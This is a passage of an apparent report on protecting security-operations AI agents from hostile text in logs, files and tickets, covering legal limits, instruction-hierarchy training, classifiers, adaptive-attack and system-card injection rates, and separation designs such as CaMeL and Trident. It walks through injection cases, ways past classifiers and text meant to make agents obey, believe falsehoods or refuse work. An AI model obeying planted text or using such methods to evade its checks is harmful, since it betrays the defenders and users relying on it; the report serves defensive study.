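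The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Mantis's active version closely fits this description because the defender's text causes the attacker's computer to run a program. The Act has no exception for victims of an attack.

Section 3 of the same Act could conceivably apply to some passive traps. It covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer or program, even temporarily, and a context bomb is meant to stop the attacker's program from working. The defender's best argument is that planting text in their own account is an authorised act on their own computer, and that the intruder chose to fetch it. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but the wording of the Act doesn't rule one out.

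Many other countries have similar laws because they have joined the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. Article 2 requires them to criminalise intentional access to a computer "without right". The convention's explanatory report says this phrase leaves room for established legal defences such as consent, self-defence and necessity, so a counterattack might be lawful in some countries in an emergency. But a defender whose attacker is abroad may have to comply with both countries' laws, and often won't know which country the attacker's machine is in before counterattacking.

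## How well trained resistance and filters hold up

Planted text stopped many of the attacking agents in Tracebit's tests, and some of those agents ran on models that defenders also use. Developers try to protect agents from such text mainly by training the model to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that label text or actions as, for example, "safe" or "suspicious". Both methods depend on recognising hostile text, or at least the dangerous action it leads to.

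### Training a model to rank its sources

The best-known training method came from OpenAI in April 2024. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. They proposed that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the developer's standing instructions, then to the user's requests, and last to anything a tool returns, such as a web page.

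A model that obeyed only the top rank would be useless, so the training had to teach it which lower-ranked instructions are acceptable. For example, a model that a developer sets up to sell cars should comply if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer orders it to sell a car for a dollar. To teach the model to follow acceptable instructions, the researchers split requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

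The researchers treated tool output more strictly, assuming that no instruction in it was legitimate. To produce examples, they rewarded a second model for confusing the first with text planted in search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to follow the ranking did better on all the main security tests than a version trained without it, in one case by 63%. It also resisted more injections from tools that the training had not covered. Only describing the ranking in the model's instructions worked much less well. However, on two tests, the trained model rejected more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues also thought it was "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

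Ranking text by its source also depends on the harness labelling that source correctly. At ambient-code, the workflow presented an outsider's file as the project's own rules, and in a team of agents a subagent can pass on an attacker's words under its own name. Even when the label is correct, a model may misjudge the source. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which suggests that models judge who is speaking more by the style of the text than by the markers around it. That may be why imitated formatting worked so well in Pandey and Bhujang's logs.

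The rankings are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published training method goes beyond three or four levels. A SOC agent may have to weigh company policy, an analyst's request, another agent's report, a colleague's old note and a stranger's log entry.

### Classifiers that screen text and actions

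An input classifier checks a file or tool result for signs of injection before the main model acts on it. An action classifier checks the tool calls the model proposes and blocks any that look dangerous. Claude Code's auto mode uses both. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic argues that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed".

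Good classifiers can make injection attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Since the original safeguards barely reduced the success rate, a buyer can tell very little about how well a product resists injection just from knowing that it has protection.

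The weakest part of Anthropic's argument is the assumption that the two layers fail independently. If planted text makes a dangerous step look like ordinary work, the input classifier may miss the text and the action classifier the step. Friendly Fire worked in much this way. Researchers have defeated automatic approval modes more than once, and Anthropic does not present its own as a guarantee.

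### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Published defences often look excellent in the papers that introduce them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each one. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The defences included carefully worded instructions, special training, classifiers and checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Some were meant to stop injections, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model.

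Most of the papers that introduced the 12 defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injections let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of the four classifiers failed 71% of the time. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively beat every defence they faced, including in some cases where automated attacks had failed.

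The original results were so much better because researchers had mostly tested their defences on known attacks, or on general-purpose ones not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues also found that adding more classifiers did not solve the problem.

These results are close to a worst case. The researchers gave the attacker ample computing power and, in the automated tests of classifiers, revealed the classifier's score after each attempt. An outsider who writes to a company's logs gets no score and may not even know whether an agent read the entry. The researchers also tested each defence in isolation and used models from 2025 or earlier. The 90% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often attacks on a well-designed SOC would succeed, but it shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety.

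Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. Most attacks a SOC sees may be unsophisticated, if the noisy intrusions the NCSC described in November are typical.

### Injection rates in recent system cards

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for their own models, though Anthropic publishes far more than its competitors. The figures below come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Both companies have since released newer models.

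| Model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks on coding, tool use and screen control | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same test | 15 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with input classifiers | Same test | 200 per scenario | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
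| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of text returned by tools | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

The security company Gray Swan ran the test with fixed attacks, using 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from another company. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts.

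The same model's score on such a test can change. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, probably because its results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

For the coding test, Gray Swan trained an attacking program against earlier Claude models, using the same 40 scenarios as the test itself. Without input classifiers, Opus 5 let 2.68% of attempts succeed. This was much better than Fable 5.1, although Opus 5 had done worse than Fable 5.1 against the fixed attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 did better still, at 0.3%. Because Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 swapped order between the two tests, a SOC can't choose the safest model from one test.

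Anthropic considers the coding test favorable to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact set-up and risk detection with each attempt. But Gray Swan did not retrain the program against the newest models, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. The test has also become harder over time. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, with 200 attempts allowed. Fable 5.1 scored worse, probably more because the attacker was stronger than because the model was weaker.

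OpenAI's results depend heavily on where the hostile text comes from. When OpenAI's attacking model addressed GPT-5.6 Sol directly, as a user would, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Text planted in material that the model read through a tool succeeded 3.77% of the time, and this is the kind of hostile text that a SOC's agent mostly faces. The rates for the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic points out that these are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

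VentureBeat compared the main developers' safety documents in about June 2026. Only Anthropic showed how the success rate of injection attacks rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests redirected about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs in the Gray Swan test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A SOC's evidence would presumably trigger the cyber classifier often, so a company that pays for Fable 5.1 may have Opus 4.8 reading its logs. In this test, at least, Opus 4.8 resisted injections about as well as Fable 5.1.

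### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In early 2026, the equivalent figure for Opus 4.6 was less reassuring. Its system card, as cited by Hamsen and colleagues, estimates a 21.7% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. Hamsen and colleagues also give 40.7% in 100 attempts for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% in only ten attempts for the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

Suppose that each attempt against Opus 4.6 has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 78.3%, so:

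(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.783, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24% per attempt.

The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.783^10 ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

A model that failed 0.24% of the time would still resist four attempts in a row 99% of the time, so Claude's refusals of hackerbot-claw are consistent with that rate. Fable 5.1 seems to be better, though the comparison is rough because the two models faced different tests. Its fixed-attack results include five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

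Tests in which no attack succeeds need the same caution. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. A system that failed on 0.24% of attempts would still have about a 17% chance of resisting all 720.

Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. In Anthropic's coding test with input classifiers, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, 200 of them would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker broke 18, because the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern when it controlled a computer screen. According to VentureBeat, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If later attempts had been independent and succeeded at that rate, the chance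 of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6%.

A public challenge gives another reason to doubt the calculation. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret. Willison reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although a 0.24% success rate would have produced about 15 successes. The assistant had specific instructions not to reveal secrets in response to email, and this target may have been hard to beat. A benchmark average can greatly overstate the risk to one system and understate it for another.

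Repeated attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker who sees why one failed can improve the next. The hundredth attempt may then be much more likely to work than the first. The defender can learn too, and might block a sender after a few obvious failures.

The pattern still matters because an attacker agent doesn't get bored and can keep trying at little expense. If it spreads its attempts over thousands of organisations, it will probably reach some weak set-ups, even if most targets are as resistant as Irarrázaval's. A SOC's agent also reads far more hostile text than an office assistant does. A single scan of a web server can leave thousands of log entries, and the agent could make a mistake on any it reads.

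### Why a filter for commands misses false evidence

All of these rates concern planted instructions. Anthropic defines robustness as how rarely an attacker can get the model to follow one. Such a test would not penalize a model for believing a false explanation in a log or, presumably, for stopping work because of a refusal trigger.

An input classifier trained on injections mainly detects text meant to direct the model, so it may miss false evidence that contains no such text. A forged approval, like the false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's logs, can match a genuine one word for word, and a classifier given only the text can't distinguish them.

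Nasr and colleagues found that many of the texts that got past classifiers showed no obvious harmful intent, and that a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless texts. The problem is probably worse in a SOC, where ordinary evidence is full of attack commands and arguments about who has permission to do what. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 log entries a day, ten of which contain planted text. A classifier that caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless entries would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

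An action classifier has little evidence of manipulation to detect because the agent's response can look normal. Triage agents routinely close harmless alerts, and closing a real one by mistake is the same action. To detect the error, the classifier would have to investigate the alert again, and the same false evidence might mislead it too.

Ranking instructions does not help much either. A log entry can have the lowest rank and still be the agent's only information about what a visitor did, so the agent has to draw conclusions from it even if it ignores every order in it. A SOC that wants to know whether its agent would accept a forged approval therefore has to test that separately, by mixing forged approvals in with real ones.

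## Keeping the model that reads away from the power to act

Training and filters make hostile text less likely to fool a model. Privilege separation limits what can happen when the text does fool one. The model that reads the attacker's file has no tools. Another part of the system has them and never sees the file. An attacker who takes complete control of the model reading the file can then change only the answers it gives.

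### A reader, a planner and a controller

The best-known version comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, handles anything an outsider might have written. Willison advises designers to expect the quarantined model to "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two.

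Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and reports back only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, having never read the email itself.

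Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass the answer itself to the privileged model. An attacker can't hide an order in a category name like "invoice". This matters in security work because a triage verdict is usually a choice from a short list.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets hostile text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker can also still use the summary to try to trick its reader, who in a SOC is the analyst.

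### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the paper's example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model looks up the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

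The paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose an analyst asks a CaMeL agent to find the network address behind a suspicious email and block it at the firewall. The agent would work like this:

1. The privileged model sees the analyst's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the address and blocks that address.
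2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email. It labels the contents with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter gives it the email's labels too.
4. Before the firewall call, the interpreter checks a policy that someone wrote in advance as ordinary code. If the policy forbids blocking addresses that came from outsiders, the interpreter refuses the call or asks a person to approve it.

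The interpreter applies the policy without checking whether the email is hostile, so clever wording cannot change how the policy is applied. It also treats honest emails the same way. This would be a nuisance in a SOC, where many addresses worth blocking appear first in text written by outsiders.

The design also helps privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so it can be a small model on the defender's own machines, and the company that hosts the privileged model never sees the evidence. This might have suited Hugging Face's responders in July 2026, since a hosted privileged model that never receives attack commands receives less that could trigger a refusal. Nobody has publicly tested this during an incident.

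### CaMeL stops planted orders but finishes fewer tasks

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites published results in which CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. In the paper's own test, GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% of tasks, but 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

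Others who ran CaMeL themselves also found that it stopped every AgentDojo attack, though it did less work. It completed only 29 of the 97 tasks in a test for *SecureClaw* (2026). *Trident* (2026) reports somewhat better results on AgentDojo and much worse ones on ReplanInject, a new set of tasks in which the agent mostly has to read something before it can know what to do. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested 60 open-ended tasks of this kind. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, used attacks that make false claims about the task in progress. The completion rates below are for runs without an attack:

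| Test | Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% |
| False claims about the task | Average of five models | 95.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% |
| ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |

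The zero in the last row is no achievement, because an agent that finishes nothing gives an attacker little to exploit.

Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that needed several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models probably write better plans, but they still can't account for content they haven't read.

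CaMeL also costs more to run. In *Trident*'s tests with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, it cost 3.4 cents a task, compared with 1.2 cents without a defence. At that rate, a SOC would pay an extra $22,000 for a million alerts, probably less than it would spend on people to write and update the policies and answer approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he finds such policies hard to think through.

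### Labels can disappear between agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. The separation failed there because that agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the planted order and emailed the data to the attacker. Triedman and colleagues had exploited the same kind of handover in teams of agents without CaMeL.

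The remedy is to send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all of the attacks without any protection, so they were not very strong. But the separate channels don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so they should also keep better-written malicious orders out of the next agent's instructions.

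### Rules for a whole response to an alert

CaMeL checks each tool call by itself, but a SOC's procedures often concern the order of events. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a program that checks the whole plan before any of it runs. The paper sets out seven rules for a simplified SOC. For example, the agent must confirm which machine is affected before isolating it, and must request approval from the incident response team before any strong action. It must also resolve or escalate every ticket it opens, and it may never block a network address that came from untrusted text.

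The researchers then wrote seven unsafe plans, each of which broke one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one with an untrusted address. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. One of the unsafe plans never isolated the compromised machine, which would help an intruder.

With these rules, the checker can make sure that an agent looks at the evidence, but not that it draws the right conclusion or takes the right action. The researchers' example of a safe plan scans the email's attachments, but no later step uses the result, so the agent would isolate the workstation even if the scan found nothing.

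### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate reading from acting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for doing so. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

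| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer | The answer about that document |
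| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model plans | Whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values inside the program, within the policy |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Which action the model chose at the start |

Map-reduce would suit a lot of triage. If one model reads 50 log entries together, a hostile entry can affect its judgement of the other 49. Map-reduce gives each entry to a separate copy of the model, so a hostile entry can affect only its own label. But that label may be all an intruder wants to change, and this pattern still lets them try.

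### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler guide is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which lists three properties an agent can have:

- It processes text that an untrustworthy person may have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until there is a reliable way to detect injections. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

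Most defender agents can't give up hostile text, so a SOC has to choose between the other two properties. A malware-analysis agent could run samples on an isolated machine that holds no company data. A triage agent could search sensitive logs as long as it only reports to an analyst. An agent that reads raw logs and isolates machines has all three properties, so under the rule it needs supervision. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background jobs where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. A SOC that wants to stop intruders overnight has this problem.

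Meta also says the rule doesn't cover "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in the agent's response. Misinformation may be the most serious outcome for a SOC, because the SOC bought the triage agent for its answers.

### Datadog's three permitted words

Hamsen and colleagues published a small workflow that shows how much separation can achieve. It uses Claude to label pull requests by their titles and is simpler than the triage workflow that hackerbot-claw attacked.

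An ordinary script first copies the pull request's title and number into a file. Claude may read that file and edit one other, where it must write "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation". Ordinary code then checks that the second file contains one of those words and stops the job with an error if it doesn't. Only the final step, which adds the label, receives the credential for changing pull requests.

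Suppose a pull request's title takes complete control of Claude. If Claude writes the wrong one of the three words, the pull request gets the wrong label. If it writes anything else, or nothing, the job fails. It can't label any other pull request, because the final step takes the pull request's number from GitHub, not Claude. It also can't publish a strange story, because its output has no room for free text. The attacker can therefore cause only four outcomes, none of which does much harm.

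The limits on Claude's tools matter as much as where the credential is. The workflow gives write permission to the whole job, so a model that could run shell commands might find another way to use that permission. Hamsen and colleagues therefore advise against giving a model such tools unless it needs them.

An attacker could also get the wrong label without controlling Claude. If a pull request that changes the login code is titled "Fix typos in the documentation", Claude should label it "documentation", because it is given only the title. Every part of the workflow would have worked correctly. In Datadog's example, the label has no further effect, but if another workflow let documentation changes skip the security review, the wrong label could let hostile code through without one.

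### When the verdict does the damage

Many SOC agents are in a similar position. In a triage agent built on Datadog's model, a quarantined model would read an alert and write "benign" or "malicious", ordinary code would check the word, and another component would close the alert or isolate the machine. An attacker can't add a third action but may not need one, because a wrong "benign" hides a real intrusion and a wrong "malicious" can cut off a healthy server, as in the harmful automatic responses that Nguyen and Addington studied. A false claim of authority like the ones Pandey and Bhujang planted in logs could produce the wrong word without breaking any rule.

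*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker steers the agent down a harmful branch of a plan that the trusted model wrote. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested a defence called COBRA on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The complete system blocked every attack. With the protection relevant to each attack switched off, 174 of 199 succeeded, so having a trusted model write the plan was not enough.

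Zhang and colleagues measured how often false claims mislead an agent that keeps to its task. In one of their 90 cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to rely on the shop's record, which allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives a false reason for paying $1,074.99. Across all the cases and five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence. Restricting which tools the agent may use, and how, lowered the rate only to 15.4%, because a fooled agent still uses the tools its task requires, such as the refund tool.

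CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%, partly because the researchers' policies required important values, such as amounts, to come from trusted fields, and probably also because CaMeL finished so few tasks. Separation can therefore help against false evidence when a trusted record contains the right answer and someone has told the system to use it.

A SOC has such records for some questions, such as an inventory that can show which machine has a particular name. But often no record shows whether a login at midnight came from an employee or from an intruder with the employee's password, so the agent has to infer the answer from evidence the intruder may have shaped. Zhang and colleagues left out cases in which the source is the proper authority on the question. They say that detecting a lie in those cases usually takes independent evidence.

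Separation doesn't prevent refusals either, because a refusal trigger can still stop a quarantined model.

### Investigations need plans that can change

CaMeL is also awkward for investigations because it fixes the plan before reading the evidence. An analyst may start with a strange login, find that the account recently opened a file on a server, and then discover a program on that server that nobody recognises. The analyst could not have planned the last step at the start. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about debugging, where the next step depends on what the failure log reveals.

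CaMeL's plans can include alternatives, such as "if the attachment is malicious, isolate the machine", but the privileged model has to write them in advance. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a plan that changes along the way, while *Trident* cites a broader count of 20. By either count, CaMeL's results on AgentDojo make it look much better suited to investigation than it is.

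CaMeL's policies add to the problem by blocking calls that contain nothing from an attacker, only because those calls depend on untrusted data. This happened in 574 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, which included runs with and without attacks. CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of the 1,215 runs.

*Trident* lets the plan change. A planning model still never reads hostile text, but it can question a second model that does. When the planner needs to see an answer, the second model must choose it from a fixed set, such as yes or no. A third model writes the task's rules using only trusted information. Ordinary software checks every output and counts how many bits of information the planner learns, with a yes-or-no answer counting as one bit. If the planner can learn at most *b* bits in total, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^*b* courses of action. *Trident* proves this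 limit, and the proof was checked in the proof-checking language Lean.

The limit is loose in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 24 bits, which allows about 17 million courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the tests, so the researchers credit their results to the rules, the user's approvals and keeping the raw text from the planner. Even a tight budget wouldn't protect a triage verdict, because choosing between "benign" and "malicious" takes only one bit.

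Trident still did far better than CaMeL on ReplanInject. Under attack, it completed between 54% and 74% of tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed less than 10%. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of the tasks most like an investigation, in which the agent's next step depends on the text it reads. A Trident run cost between 10 and 24 cents, compared with less than five cents for an agent with no defence.

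Trident's security also depends partly on the user. No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, and the strongest adaptive attack had a 10.0% success rate. Users saw about one request per run, and fewer than one in ten of those requests showed the attacker's action. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous request, so a tired analyst's results might be closer to those of a user who approves everything.

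### Read-only access and sandboxes

A SOC could instead let an investigating agent follow the evidence freely but give it tools that only read. The agent could search any log it liked, but couldn't isolate a machine, delete a file or send an email. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. The agent would keep most of its usefulness, because investigation is mainly reading. The remaining risks are a wrong verdict and leaks through the agent's searches. For example, looking up a web address supplied by an attacker may contact the attacker's server, so a read-only tool should search only inside the company or use services the SOC trusts.

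Datadog applies least privilege to its automated jobs as well. Hamsen and colleagues describe a system that issues each job a short-lived credential with only the permissions it needs, and a project to find and delete unused secrets across thousands of repositories. If a fooled agent steals a short-lived credential, the credential may expire before the attacker can use it, and it gives little access.

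An agent that has to run programs, as in malware analysis or code review, needs a sandbox too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that every agent should use one where possible, with only the network connections its work requires. They warn that an agent can still leak data through the results it sends out of the sandbox. The security company Sophos points out that the sandbox in OpenClaw, the agent software that Boost Security linked to hackerbot-claw, is optional. OpenClaw's documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

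## How a defender agent should treat what an attacker wrote

Sandboxes and restricted permissions limit what a fooled agent can do, but a SOC still has to decide how its agent should treat hostile text. The known cases differ in how the text arrived, which agent read it and what the writer wanted. Comparing them suggests some working rules.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Channel | Reader | Aim | Known result |
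|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackerbot-claw | Bug reports and a project's instruction file | Claude, sorting issues or reviewing code | Obey | Claude refused all four attempts |
| Hades | Comment in a malicious package | Any model scanning the file | Obey or stop | No product known to have failed |
| macOS.Gaslight | Fake error messages inside a program | A model analysing malware | Believe, then stop | No product known to have failed |
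| GuardBreaker | Comment in a script | A model scanning code | Stop | No product known to have failed |
| False authority in logs | Fields that a visitor fills in | gpt-4o-mini, labelling entries | Believe | 68% labelled benign with no defence |
| GhostJacking | A blocked request in a firewall log | Claude Code, with access to DNS settings | Obey | Worked nine times out of ten |
| Friendly Fire | Documentation in a code library | Coding agents doing a security review | Believe | Agents ran the program; no rate published |
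| ServiceNow | A support ticket | An agent with an administrator's privileges | Obey | Worked in tests; no rate published |
| Context bombs | A decoy secret in a cloud account | Attacker agents | Stop | Runs completing an attack path fell from 91% to 15% |

In all these cases, reading the text was part of the agent's job, so telling it to avoid suspicious material would not have helped.

Whether the text suited the agent's task seems to have mattered more than where it appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused hackerbot-claw's orders even when they appeared in a project's instruction file, but it usually followed the GhostJacking text, which came from the log of a blocked request. Tenet may also have put more effort into wording the GhostJacking text.

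An agent that never followed instructions in a file could still believe a false statement in it, or stop working when it reached a forbidden subject. A SOC therefore needs rules for all three of the attacker's aims, and another rule for actions that the SOC can't undo.

### Attacker text is evidence and carries no authority

The clearest published version of this rule is in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. It puts root rules, which nobody can override, first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and default guidelines. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs rank below all of these and have no authority by default. A model must treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow".

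One of OpenAI's examples resembles alert triage. A developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam and wants only a yes or no. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is not spam, but the right answer is still yes.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither description mentions a change to this rule.

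The rule has an exception that matters in security work. Users can give authority to a file without saying so. If someone asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's instruction files and relevant comments in the code, and to trust an instruction file in the current folder more than a stray text file among the user's downloads. That is sensible when the user's own team wrote the project, but when an agent reviews a stranger's code, the stranger wrote the instruction file too. Hackerbot-claw's orders reached Claude as project rules in this way, and the documentation in Friendly Fire benefited from similar trust.

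OpenAI partly allows for this by telling the model to consider how much the user knows about the text and how much control they have over it. A SOC should not leave that to the model's judgement. It can state in the agent's standing instructions that nothing in the material under review has authority, even files that normally would.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains nearly the same rule. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the company deploying Claude and the user. It should treat documents, search results, tool results and the reports that subagents return to an orchestrator only as information. An orchestrator that followed this rule would not have obeyed instructions in the web pages that Triedman and colleagues' subagents passed on, though it might still have believed the false error reports in them. Claude also need not follow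 instructions from other parties' agents, and it may treat those agents with suspicion if they turn out to be hostile.

Under the constitution, Claude should take into account that an email contains instructions when deciding what to do, rather than disregard planted instructions completely. For a phishing analyst, their presence may be the most useful fact in the email.

Anthropic also says that Claude can be less wary of an unverified instruction if it asks for more caution. Its example is a user's message claiming that the company deploying Claude wants it to avoid swearing, which is harmless to obey even if the claim is false. Applying this guidance to evidence would be risky for a SOC, because GuardBreaker and Gaslight were meant to make the model too cautious to continue. A defender agent should be as suspicious of text that tells it to stop as of text that tells it to go ahead.

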